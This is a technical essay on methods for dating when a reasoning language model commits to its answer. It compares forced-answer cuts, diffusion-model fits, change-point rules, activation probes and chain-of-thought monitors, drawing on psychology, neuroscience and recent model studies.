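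Forced answers can have the same problem, because a model asked for an answer right after writing one can copy it. Scalena and colleagues interrupted the reasoning only at the ends of sentences, so a sentence that both completes the calculation and states the result produces one large rise, whether progress within it was gradual or sudden.

Researchers can count how many boundary sentences contain the first mention of the final answer. In those sentences, a cut just before the answer shows how much of the rise in confidence came earlier in the sentence. If confidence is already high at the cut, the model had the answer before writing it. If confidence is still low, the calculation may have been incomplete, or the forcing prompt may have failed to draw out an answer that the next few words would have revealed. Letting the model continue freely from the cut to the end of the sentence, several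 times, would help distinguish these two cases. If nearly all the continuations state the same answer, the reasoning before the cut had already determined it.

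## Using accumulation models, and knowing when not to

Psychologists often use an accumulation model to explain the speed and accuracy of an answer that forms gradually. An influential one is the diffusion model, which Ratcliff (1978) developed for memory experiments. Because it assumes that a decision ends when the evidence reaches a bound, fitting it to forced answers could measure commitment, but only if the model's assumptions hold. Several of them are doubtful for a reasoning trace.

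### From noisy evidence to a choice

Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots in which some move together, to the left or to the right, and the rest move at random. Each moment gives a little evidence for one direction or the other, and the viewer keeps a running total. The diffusion model describes this with four quantities:

- The drift is the average amount of evidence gained per second. It is higher when more dots move together.
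- The noise is the random variation around that average from moment to moment. It explains why the same stimulus can lead to different answers at different times.
- The bounds are two totals, one for each answer. The decision ends when the running total reaches either of them.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the dots and pressing a key.

Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, illustrate this with a total that moves one step at a time from a point midway between the bounds. Standard formulas for such random walks give the accuracy and average length of their three examples:

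| Chance that a step favours the right answer | Steps from the start to each bound | Correct answers | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 98% | 48 |
| 55% | 10 | 88% | 76 |
| 55% | 6 | 77% | 32 |

Weaker evidence makes decisions slower and less accurate, while closer bounds make them faster and less accurate. The model can therefore separate difficulty from caution, which an average reaction time can't do.

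The two changes also affect the spread of response times differently. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, weaker evidence typically delays slow responses (the 90th percentile) about four times as much as fast ones (the 10th percentile). Moving the bounds changes slow responses only about twice as much as fast ones. When 15 students judged moving dots, going from the easiest to the hardest stimuli lengthened slow responses by up to 300 ms and fast ones by less than 40 ms.

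### Answering when told

In a model with bounds, the person answers when ready. When the experimenter sets the response time, the simplest version of the model has no bounds. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012) describes this version, in which the person answers "right" if the total is above zero at that time and "left" if it is below.

This version predicts how d-prime grows with time. Suppose the average drift is +v for rightward motion and −v for leftward motion. The derivation takes four steps:

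1. After t seconds, the total averages +vt for rightward motion and −vt for leftward motion. The distance between the averages is 2vt.
2. Moment-to-moment noise of size s gives the total a variance of s²t, because the variances of independent pieces add up.
3. The drift also varies between trials, with standard deviation η, since people take in some stimuli better than others. A trial whose drift is off by some amount has a total that is off by t times that amount, which adds a variance of η²t².
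4. D-prime is the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or 2vt / √(η²t² + s²t).

Dividing the top and bottom by t gives:

d-prime(t) = 2v / √(η² + s²/t)

Time starts when evidence begins to accumulate, so non-decision time only delays the curve. With v = 0.2, s = 0.1 and η = 0.12, d-prime is about 1.2 after 0.1 seconds, 2.2 after 0.5 seconds and 2.6 after 1 second, and it approaches 3.3 as time increases.

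The curve levels off even without a bound because more time shrinks s²/t but leaves η² unchanged. Waiting averages out the moment-to-moment noise, but it can't correct a trial on which the drift points the wrong way. With these values, that happens on 4.8% of trials, where extra time only makes the wrong answer more certain. If the drift never varied, d-prime would be 4 after 1 second, 8 after 4 seconds, and would keep growing.

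The formula also separates rate from drift. Doubling the drift, v, doubles d-prime at every moment, so it raises the asymptote without changing how soon the curve approaches it. The speed of approach depends only on the ratio of s² to η², so a faster rate in a fitted exponential curve is not evidence of a higher drift.

### Decisions that finish before the signal

People may still use decision bounds while waiting for a signal to respond. *Annotated diffusion model papers list* says that Ratcliff introduced "implicit boundaries" for the response-signal procedure in a 1988 paper, which fitted the data that Meyer and colleagues had used for speed-accuracy decomposition. On some trials the accumulated evidence has already reached a bound when the signal comes, and on the others the decision is still open. In one version of this rule, used in *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated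 With Routing of Evidence*, a 2023 study of monkeys, the model returns the answer whose bound the evidence has reached or, if it has reached none, the answer that the evidence so far favours.

*Modeling response signal and response time data* (Ratcliff, 2006) compared that rule with one in which people guess blindly whenever the decision is unfinished. The two are hard to tell apart from accuracy alone, because guessing blindly can give the same overall accuracy as using partial information if more decisions have finished.

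Ordinary response times limit how many decisions could have finished by each moment, so Ratcliff had the same people do the task both with signals and at their own pace, and fitted both sets of data together. He also fitted two versions of a rival model, the leaky competing accumulator, in which each answer has its own total and the totals fade and suppress one another. Both versions of the diffusion model fitted well, and better than either version of the rival. But the differences in fit were too small to choose decisively between the models, so the data did not settle whether unfinished decisions supply partial information or none.

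For test questions with several options, informed guessing is a more plausible assumption than blind guessing. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* cites evidence that test takers often use incomplete knowledge to compare options or rule some out. A language model forced to answer early might do the same.

### Monkeys that stopped using the evidence

The speed-accuracy curve can level off because drift varies, because accumulation stops at a bound, or because of a leak, in which earlier evidence fades as new evidence arrives. These explanations differ on when the decision ends. With a leak, new evidence keeps affecting the decision until the signal to respond, but with a bound, the decision may have ended long before the signal.

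Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested whether accumulated evidence leaks away or accumulation stops at a bound. Two monkeys watched moving dots for a random time between 80 and 1,500 ms and reported their direction with an eye movement. The monkeys had to wait for a go signal, which came when the dots disappeared or 500 to 1,000 ms later. If they had used all the evidence equally, their sensitivity would have grown with the square root of the viewing time. It did so up to about 420 ms, then grew much more slowly.

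Models with a leak and models with a bound could both match the accuracy data well, although a formal comparison favoured the bound. For long trials, the leak models predicted that late evidence would have the most influence, because early evidence would have faded, while the bound models predicted that early evidence would, because many decisions would have ended before the late evidence arrived.

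The first test used trials lasting more than 700 ms in which the dots had no overall direction. The dots still drifted slightly one way or the other from moment to moment by chance, and early drifts predicted the monkeys' choices better than late ones. In a second test, with 18,017 trials from one monkey, Kiani and colleagues added a weak 200 ms pulse of motion at a random moment. On trials longer than 700 ms, pulses that began in the first 362 ms biased the monkey's choices, while later pulses had no detectable effect.

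Pulses kept their influence for longer when the motion was weak. A bound predicts this because weak evidence takes longer to reach it. A fixed habit of watching only the first part of each trial might have produced the same overall pattern, but it doesn't predict this difference. Kiani and colleagues allow that the decision might end without an explicit bound, for example if an early lead reinforces itself until later evidence can't reverse it.

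Monkeys often stopped using evidence well before they could respond, which matters for estimating when they committed to a choice. A researcher who assumed they were still deciding until the dots disappeared would have placed the decision too late and might have concluded that they forgot evidence they had ignored. *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* found that people also use evidence for only a limited time, and it recommends checking how long each participant uses it in each condition.

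The end of a model's trace is an equally poor guide to when its answer became fixed. The monkey experiment suggests adding evidence at different moments, letting the decision continue, and seeing when the additions stop affecting the outcome. This gives an average across many trials, so individual decisions could have ended before or after the 362 ms boundary, which comes from how the researchers grouped the pulses.

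People can also say when they think they decided. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, five people watched moving dots for a time set by the experimenter, gave their answer, and then turned a clock hand back to where it had been when they felt they had decided. The researchers first checked that participants could use the clock to report when a sound occurred.

### Does a reasoning trace accumulate evidence?

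Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the diffusion model only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. They give reasoning tasks as an example of decisions that may have several stages. A model's long reasoning trace differs from a judgement about moving dots in at least three ways.

A language model has the whole question before it starts writing, so the trace adds the results of the model's own work rather than new observations. Progress is also unlikely to be steady. A model might use 500 tokens to set up an equation and 20 to solve it, and a constant drift would describe neither stretch. Finally, the steps depend on one another, so an arithmetic slip in the second line of a calculation can carry through to the end. In the diffusion model, noise averages out because it is independent from moment to moment.

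Some tasks do give a language model its evidence piece by piece. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven open models a series of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard task had 40 letters, with a requested difference of four between the targets (e.g. 22 against 18). They filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last. The model then either answered directly or reasoned first, starting from the same conversation in both cases.

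To find out which letters influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues estimated an integration kernel, a set of weights showing how much the evidence at each position affects the choice. They coded each letter x as +1 for target A, −1 for target B and 0 for anything else, and then found the weights w that best predicted the model's final preference for A over B:

preference = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + error

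Perfect counting gives every position the same weight. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and the middle ones had hardly any. When the models reasoned before answering, the weights were nearly equal.

The models' direct answers also had an average log loss close to that of a coin toss, and usually slightly worse. A model can have a log loss this high and still be right more than half the time, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but always 95% confident has a log loss of 1.23, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

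Practice didn't help in a second experiment, where the models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without reasoning, and learned after each game whether they had been right. Over the games, their log loss rose and the last letter gained influence, yet they became more confident. So feedback in the conversation can't be relied on to prepare a model for forced answers the way training prepares people for a response signal.

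### A count written in the text

The traces suggest how reasoning evened out the weights. In the examples Xue and colleagues selected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them. The researchers also measured attention, which indicates how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next. Even after reasoning, the models' attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones when they produced the final answer. In the selected traces, some attention also went to the written counts. This fits a model that counts in its text and then takes its answer from those counts.

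The length of the reasoning also suggests that the model recounted the letters rather than accumulating evidence to a bound. The reasoning grew markedly longer with more letters, but only slightly shorter as the difference between the targets became clearer. A recount has to go through every letter whatever the margin, whereas accumulation to a bound should take noticeably longer when the evidence is weak.

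We can infer little about the model's method from the equal weights. In a random series, every position matters equally to the correct answer, so any method that reliably gets the answer right will produce equal weights. For example, a model could keep a running total, count all the As and then all the Bs, or sort the letters into two piles.

A written recount can also produce a curve that looks like noisy accumulation. Suppose 22 of the 40 letters are A and 18 are B, in random order, and the model recounts them in sequence without error. If it is forced to answer partway through and names whichever letter is ahead, choosing at random when they are tied, its accuracy will be:

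| Letters recounted before the cut | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forced answers | 50% | 64% | 73% | 85% | 100% |

A researcher could fit a drift and a noise level to these figures, although the counting has no noise and the running total is written in the text. The fit would describe the order of the letters and the speed of the recount. If the model counted all the As before the Bs, the same letters would give a different curve.

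None of this rules out an internal accumulator. Xue and colleagues favour the view that reasoning constructs the count, but they didn't test whether the models' activations already held a running count before the reasoning began. If they did, reasoning might only have made that count easier to use. This is plausible because earlier research they cite found a running character count inside a production model, which used it to predict line breaks. Attention also doesn't prove influence, and the selected traces can't show how often models recount. The researchers suggest looking for the count in the activations after each letter, and altering the written counts to see whether the answer changes.

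The same caution applies to fitted parameters. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and language models look for the one button out of four that showed red 90% of the time; the others showed red half the time. They fitted an accumulation model with a memory parameter for whether recent evidence, early evidence or neither counted more. Across eight language models, extended reasoning reduced the accuracy lost through poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but that lost through poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. They describe the fitted parameters as explanations of behaviour, and separately found patterns in the activations of gpt-oss-20b that correlated with the fitted model's predictions. This correlation is stronger evidence of an internal counterpart than a good fit alone, but it is still only a correlation.

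### Before fitting a drift or a bound

In research on the brain, according to *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, accumulation models can serve as abstract descriptions of a computation, with no claim about what any neuron does. Researchers can use them for traces in the same spirit, to summarise or predict forced answers. Calling a fitted bound the moment of commitment requires more, and the data should first pass these checks:

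- The task has a fixed set of answers, and the researcher can say what counts as evidence for each. The d-prime formula above applies only to two.
- The log-odds of the eventual answer change by about the same average amount per token early and late in the reasoning. If they change mainly when the model finishes a calculation or states a result, a constant drift is the wrong description.
- After allowing for noise in the readings, successive changes in log-odds are independent, and simulated traces with sudden jumps fit worse than simulated diffusion.
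- One set of parameters predicts both the accuracy of forced answers and the lengths of uninterrupted traces, as in Ratcliff's joint fits. Trace length may include a long stretch of checking after the answer is fixed, so the fit has to allow for that time separately.
- Each experimental change affects the parameter it should. Harder questions should lower the drift and leave the bounds alone, while a request for more care should move the bounds apart. The 4-to-1 and 2-to-1 patterns in response times offer a further test, using long and short traces in place of slow and fast responses.
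- Evidence inserted late has less effect on the final answer than the same evidence inserted early, when the model is free to continue after both. A curve that levels off is not enough, because drift variation and leaks also level it off.
- The fitting program recovers the right parameters from artificial traces with known drifts and bounds, and doesn't report a convincing bound for artificial traces that have none.
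- For any claim about an internal accumulator, the researcher has found a matching quantity in the activations and shown that changing it changes the answer, with the written text held constant.

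## Dating commitment in a single trace

A researcher who doubts that a trace follows an accumulation model can still try to date the decision directly from the forced answers at successive cuts. Different rules for doing this can give very different dates for the same trace, and noise makes some rules date the decision too early and others too late.

### One trace, three dates

Suppose a researcher cuts a trace at ten evenly spaced points and measures, at each one, the probability of the answer that the trace ends with:

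| Cut | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The simplest rule dates commitment to the first cut at which the model gives its final answer. If the model gives that answer whenever the answer's probability is above one half, the rule dates commitment to cut 2. *Drop the Act* uses this kind of rule but looks for the correct answer instead of the final one.

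At cuts 3 and 4 the model would give a different answer, and from cut 5 onwards it gives the final one every time. Rules based on the last change in answer and on the largest rise in probability both pick cut 5, where the probability rises by 36 points. The smoothed version in *Oops, Wait* also picks cut 5, because the gap between the average of four readings and the average of the next four is widest there (0.46 against 0.87).

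A researcher who requires confidence might date the decision to the point where the probability rises above 0.9 and stays there, which is cut 7. Depending on the criterion, the model then decides 22%, 56% or 78% of the way through the same trace. All three dates are valid because they mark different events. The model could first have given its answer at cut 2, it stopped changing its answer at cut 5, and it was nearly certain by cut 7.

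First appearance can also mean the first time the answer occurs in the written text. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) used this point in *TERMINATOR* to train a program that stops a model early. Searching for matching text gave them many false positives (an answer of 4, for example, can also appear in "Step 4"), so they had another language model find where the reasoning first arrives at the answer.

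### When people answer more than once

Psychologists have also collected several responses within one trial. In Johns and colleagues' experiment on finding a sentence's subject, participants could switch keys at any of 15 tones, so a researcher could look for the last switch in each trial. But someone who has just pressed "yes" may keep pressing it to be consistent. A model's forced answers can't influence one another in this way, because each comes from a separate copy of the trace.

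People sometimes reverse a decision after they have begun to act on it. In a 2009 experiment, Resulaj, Kiani, Wolpert and Shadlen had people judge the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but on a small share of trials the hand changed course to the other target partway through the movement. These reversals corrected errors more often than they caused them. The researchers proposed that the brain was still processing the last of the evidence when the movement began, and that this evidence could overturn the first decision.

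On those trials, the start of the movement would be the wrong date for commitment, even though the evidence had reached a bound. A model's first confident answer could likewise be the wrong date for its decision.

### How noise moves the date

Suppose a model has settled on its answer, but each of the next 20 readings has an independent 5% chance of showing a different one by accident. The chance that all 20 show the settled answer is 0.95^20, or 36%. The last-change rule therefore dates commitment too late in 64% of traces, and in those traces the error averages about 13 cuts.

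Ignoring any change that lasts only one reading would reduce that 64% to about 4%. Real errors may be harder to remove, because errors at neighbouring cuts tend to occur together.

Rules that take the first crossing of a threshold err in the opposite direction. Wang and Zhu date a thinking model's decision to the first of nine cuts from which at least six of eight free continuations are correct. If the true chance of a correct ending is 60% at every cut, each cut has a 32% chance of meeting this threshold. Over nine cuts, 97% of such traces will meet it at least once, about half of them by the second cut, even though the true chance of success never rises towards the 75% that six out of eight implies.

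### How far apart the cuts are

Forcing answers at several cuts in a trace shows only which two cuts a change falls between, and most studies report the later cut as the date of the change. If the cuts are 400 tokens apart and the change is equally likely to fall anywhere between them, that date is 200 tokens too late on average. If an answer is already present at the first cut, its date has no lower limit unless the researcher also forces an answer before any reasoning.

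Adding cuts narrows the interval but creates more chances for noise to change a reading. With 40 later readings instead of 20, the last-change rule would date commitment too late in 87% of traces. A rule that ignores brief changes should therefore define "brief" in tokens, so that the definition stays the same when the spacing between cuts changes.

### Fitting a change point

A change-point fit uses all the readings to estimate the moment that best separates an earlier level from a later one. It assumes that the readings vary around a single level on each side of that moment.

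Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this idea to three open models. They forced an answer after every step and measured the answer's entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. Entropy fell from high to low 30 to 34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52 to 56% of the way through on hard ones.

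To detect the change while a model is still reasoning, they used CUSUM, a method from the 1950s. At each step i, CUSUM updates a running score S:

Sᵢ = the larger of 0 and Sᵢ₋₁ + log(f₁ / f₀)

Here f₁ is the likelihood of the new entropy reading after the change, and f₀ is its likelihood before the change. Readings that look settled raise the score, and others lower it. The method signals a change when the score reaches a threshold, h. If no change ever occurs and the readings are independent, the average wait for a false alarm is at least eʰ readings, so a threshold of 4.6 gives an average of at least 100. That threshold also delays the alarm by about three readings if each reading after the change adds 1.5 to the score on average.

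Xu and colleagues cite a proof that detectors of this kind can still find a shift when the readings depend on one another, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays the same. Stopping at the alarm also saved far fewer tokens than the dates suggest, an average of 11.1% across the models and test sets.

Their evidence for an abrupt change is weaker than it looks. They aligned the traces at each one's steepest fall in entropy before averaging them, so the average was bound to show a sharp fall there, even if most traces had settled gradually. Entropy also can't show which answer the model favours, so it could miss a switch from one confident answer to another.

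Nagle and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They aligned 3,200 traces at the first appearance of the final answer and found that the model's average confidence in its next token rose sharply at that point. The rise was hard to see in a single trace. They compare this to brain recordings, in which researchers average many trials to detect a response too faint to see in one.

With a finished trace, the researcher can fit the change point by least squares. For each possible date, they average the readings before it and the readings from it onwards, then add up the squared distances of all the readings from their own average. The date with the smallest total fits best. The table gives the totals for the invented trace, both in probability and in log-odds, with a steady rise for comparison:

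| Fit | Squared error in probability | Squared error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Step at cut 4 | 0.258 | 12.8 |
| Step at cut 5 | 0.095 | 6.6 |
| Step at cut 6 | 0.210 | 7.7 |
| Step at cut 7 | 0.259 | 6.0 |
| Straight line, no step | 0.094 | 3.2 |

The best date for the commitment is cut 5 when the trace is measured in probability. If the noise is independent and bell-shaped and every cut is equally plausible beforehand, cut 5 gets more than 90% of the weight. In log-odds, the best date is cut 7, but cut 5 is nearly as good, and covering 90% of the weight requires the whole range from cut 5 to cut 7.

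On the probability scale, the straight line fits about as well as the best step, and on the log-odds scale it fits much better, even though it has one fewer parameter. This is a reason to doubt both dates. The interval around a change point shows where the step would be if there were one, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the trace contains a step.

### Studies of the last change

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence and recorded every change. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in 32% of queries overall, but the rate varied widely by task. In the unsmoothed data, it changed in 81% of traces on mathematics problems, 41% on multiple-choice questions, 47% when the model had to write a search query, and 2% when it had to choose a software tool from a list.

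Many of the changes were brief. On the mathematics problems, the model left an answer and returned to it within three sentences about three times per trace, on average. Datta and colleagues therefore applied a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only after it has held for a set number of sentences. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, smoothing reduced the average number of changes per trace from 14.3 to 2.1. The average share of tokens after the last change rose from 16.4% to 32.9%, which dates the decision to 67% of the way through the trace instead of 84%.

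Smoothing also affects their best-known figure, the 760 tokens that Qwen3-4B wrote after its last change. That figure matches the average across the four tasks after smoothing, but the unsmoothed average is about 550. Both averages weight the tasks equally, including tool selection, where only about a dozen of the 1,000 smoothed traces contained any change.

The smoothing rule can also date commitment too early. If the model changes its answer in the last few sentences, the new answer may not last long enough to count, in which case the smoothed record ends with the answer the model abandoned. Researchers can catch this error by checking whether the smoothed record ends with the model's final answer.

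*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) also identifies the sentence after which the forced answer never changes. It divides that sentence's position by the number of sentences in the trace, so an answer that settles at the seventh of ten sentences scores 0.7. For a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the most common score was near 0 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It was around 0.8 on MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and near 0.9 on GPQA Diamond and the 2024 AIME competition.

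According to the preprint's abstract, models typically settle after 60% of the steps on mathematics tasks. This may be consistent with a peak at 0.8, because a few very early dates can pull an average well below the most common value. The abstract of Liu and Wang's published version omits the 60% figure.

They also tried stopping models early, ending the reasoning once ten sentences in a row had produced the same forced answer. For the same model, accuracy fell from 91% to 55% on 100 MATH-500 problems and from 73% to 13% on the 30 AIME problems. In at least a third of the MATH-500 traces, then, the model would later have changed an answer that had held for ten sentences. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.4%. A persistence rule can filter out accidental changes, but it doesn't distinguish a settled answer from a wrong one that lasts for a while.

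Dalton used the strictest rule of the three studies, counting an addition trace as committed only from the point where the forced answer was correct and stayed correct at every later cut. The experiment used 77 problems with four- or six-digit numbers. Three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from successive stages of its training, each wrote one trace per problem, for a total of 231. Each version then answered from its own traces and those of the other two.

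Dalton reports the results separately for each combination of writer, reader and number length. Across these combinations, 0 to 18.8% of traces had committed by the halfway point and 0 to 44.4% by the 80% point. Even at the end, the figure was only 40.0 to 84.4%, partly because the analysis included traces that ended in a wrong total and partly because it often left out the final sentence, where the model states its answer.

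On many of these problems, the models gave the right total before any reasoning but not again until near the end. The first-appearance rule would date commitment to the start of such a trace, while the last-change rule would date it close to the end. Smoothing wouldn't reconcile the two dates, because the wrong answers in the middle last too long.

### Why the published dates disagree

| Study | Rule | Models and tasks | Date |
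|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Largest rise in confidence | Gemma 4 26B, four test sets | 13–23% of tokens |
| Scalena and colleagues | Largest rise in confidence | gpt-oss-20b, four test sets | 43–68% of tokens |
| Wang and Zhu | First cut where most free continuations are correct | Five model settings, MATH-500 | 25–48% of tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | Change from high to low entropy | Three models, mixed problems | 30–34% of steps (easy), 52–56% (hard) |
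| Datta and colleagues | Last change | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 57% of tokens, or 48% after smoothing |
| Liu and Wang | Last change | 32B DeepSeek-R1 derivative, five test sets | Commonest value from near 0 to near 90% of sentences |
| Dalton | Correct from here on | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, long additions | After halfway, or never, in at least 81% of traces |

Different definitions alone could produce much of this spread. In the invented trace, the dates range from 22% to 78% for the same model and question. Wang and Zhu's rule should give especially early dates because it tests whether the model will probably succeed, and a capable model may pass that test before it has worked anything out.

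The average commitment date of 48% of the way through the trace is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The paper reports that 67 to 92% of problems crossed the threshold at the first cut, a tenth of the way through. Even if the rest crossed only at the very end, the average could be no later than about 40%. The 48% must therefore come from a different set of problems or a different threshold.

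The task can affect the date as much as the definition does. Liu and Wang found peaks from near 0 to near 90% with one model and one rule. Wang and Zhu report average dates of 13% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 63% on the hardest. A study that uses mostly easy questions will find early decisions whatever rule it applies.

The average date of commitment can depend on which traces are included, even when the date measured for each trace stays the same. When Datta and colleagues averaged the number of tokens after the last answer change, they evidently left out traces whose answer never changed. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 41% of traces, and the last change came on average 64% of the way through. If the other 59% count as decided at the start, the average date falls to 27%. Scalena and colleagues similarly removed traces on questions the model could answer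 correctly without reasoning, which should make their dates later than an average over all traces. Wang and Zhu removed problems that the model failed in all four attempts, which probably makes their dates earlier.

The gap between Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b is harder to explain, because the rule and the test sets were the same. The two models may differ in how soon they reach an answer. But the filter removes different questions for each model, and a date expressed as a fraction of the trace depends on how much the model writes after it has settled. In the data from Datta and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b's last change on mathematics came 75% of the way through at medium reasoning effort and 61% at high effort. After that change, it wrote about 310 tokens on average at medium effort and about 820 at high effort, so the lower percentage at high effort may partly reflect longer checking.

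Researchers can't tell exactly from the published averages how much of the spread comes from differences in definitions, tasks and selection. They would need the readings at every cut for the same traces, so that they could apply each definition to all of them. Publishing those readings would take little effort and let readers recalculate a date under the definition they care about.

### A procedure for dating one trace

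1. State the target and the rule before looking at the data. For example: the answer the trace ends with, and the earliest cut after which its probability stays above one half, ignoring dips shorter than 100 tokens.

2. Take several answers at each cut, or read the option probabilities. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) samples five forced answers every 30 tokens, so its readings move in steps of 0.2. If the final answer's true probability is 0.8, a single sampled answer will miss it 20% of the time, a majority of five 6% of the time, and a majority of 15 only 0.4% of the time. More samples won't remove an error that comes from the prompt, so repeat some cuts with different wording.

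3. Add closer cuts around the apparent change, and report the date as an interval between two cuts, in tokens. Give the unsmoothed date beside the smoothed one.

4. Fit a change point in both probability and log-odds, with an interval for each. To allow for dependence between neighbouring readings, simulate traces with the fitted step and equally persistent noise, refit each one, and see how far the estimated dates scatter.

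5. Apply the same rule and the same fit to simulated steady rises and noisy walks, which have no step. If the real trace favours a step over a straight line no more strongly than they do, report the stretch over which the answer formed instead of a single moment.

6. Sample free continuations from the proposed date and from later cuts before calling it commitment. If none of 20 continuations changes the answer, the true chance of a change could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 continuations without a change.

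7. When dating many traces, report how many never received a date and how many had their final answer from the start. Give the average with and without them.

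## Checking the date against activations and the written reasoning

Repeating a forced-answer measurement can't reveal an error that the forcing prompt causes. If an interrupted model tends to give the last number it wrote, it will still tend to do so when the measurement is repeated, and any rule for dating the decision will count that number as the model's preference. Checking the date therefore requires a second method that fails in different ways.

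One way to check the date is to use a probe, which reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing each token) and so needs no prompt or interruption. Another is to use a monitor, a second language model that judges which answer the written reasoning so far is leading to.

These methods aren't fully independent. The model computes its forced answer from the same activations that the probe reads, and those activations depend on the text that the monitor reads. Agreement makes a faulty prompt or a weak classifier less likely, but all three methods could find an answer that the model later abandons. Disagreement has several possible causes:

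| Result at a cut | Possible explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe predicts the final answer, but the forced answer differs | The prompt or the interruption disturbs the answer, or the probe forecasts an answer the model hasn't reached | Change the prompt, and train a probe on the question alone |
| The forced answer matches the final one, but the probe fails | The probe is too weak, or the model finishes its work after the cut | Try a stronger probe, and count the tokens after the cut |
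| Both match, but the monitor finds no answer | The text doesn't reveal the answer, or the monitor is too cautious | Test the monitor on traces that state an answer |
| Only the monitor finds the answer | The monitor solved the question itself, or the other two methods failed | Give the monitor the question without the trace |

### Three readings of the same trace

In March 2026, Boppana and colleagues applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to predict each model's own final answer. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux questions and tested them on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and 157 from GPQA Diamond.

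The probe's accuracy depended heavily on its design. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a probe that read the activations of one token at a time was right 31.9% of the time, barely above chance. A probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far, weighting some more than others, was right 88.0% of the time. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has no answer yet.

The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reply "N/A" instead of guessing. This option also delays its answers, so part of its lag behind the probe comes from its instructions.

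To summarise the lag, Boppana and colleagues measured how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace and averaged the difference in slope:

| Model and test set | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

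If slopes are measured per whole trace, a method's average slope is its total rise in accuracy. When two methods end at about the same accuracy, the difference between their slopes is then roughly the gap between them at the start. On that reading, the monitor began about 42 points behind the probe for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and later caught up. But a difference near zero means only that the gap hardly changed, so a monitor that stayed 20 points behind throughout would also score zero. The accuracy curves rule out a persistent gap like that for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, because all three methods started near chance and rose together.

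Comparison with the probes also revealed a possible fault in the forced answers. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models derived from DeepSeek-R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probes did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answers may have depended too much on whatever calculation was under way. Using the last change in the forced answer to date the decision could therefore place it too late in those traces.

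High probe confidence doesn't prove that the model has committed to an answer either. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

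### Does backtracking mark a change of mind?

Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor label the steps at which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe stayed at or above 90% confidence throughout 215 of 522 traces. These traces had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the corresponding rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

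This supports the view that backtracking often reflects real uncertainty. The abstract makes the stronger claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. But the published rates imply that about one in seven of these moments in DeepSeek-R1 came from the consistently confident traces. The other traces include any in which confidence dipped below 90%, which need not be a large shift.

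Written reconsiderations didn't line up consistently with shifts in the probe. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20% shift as in stretches without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed substantially with other window lengths and thresholds, so researchers can't use a "wait" in the text to tell when a model changed its mind.

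### A decision or a forecast?

Researchers train a probe on traces whose endings they know, so it can learn anything that helps predict the ending. It might compute the answer from the question, or detect a type of question on which the model usually picks a certain option. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, found that probes could decode the type of intervention best before reasoning began, but could decode the decision to intervene only late in the reasoning. An accurate probe also doesn't show that the reasoning has become unnecessary, because even a perfect forecast of the ending can stay constant while the model still needs the reasoning to get there.

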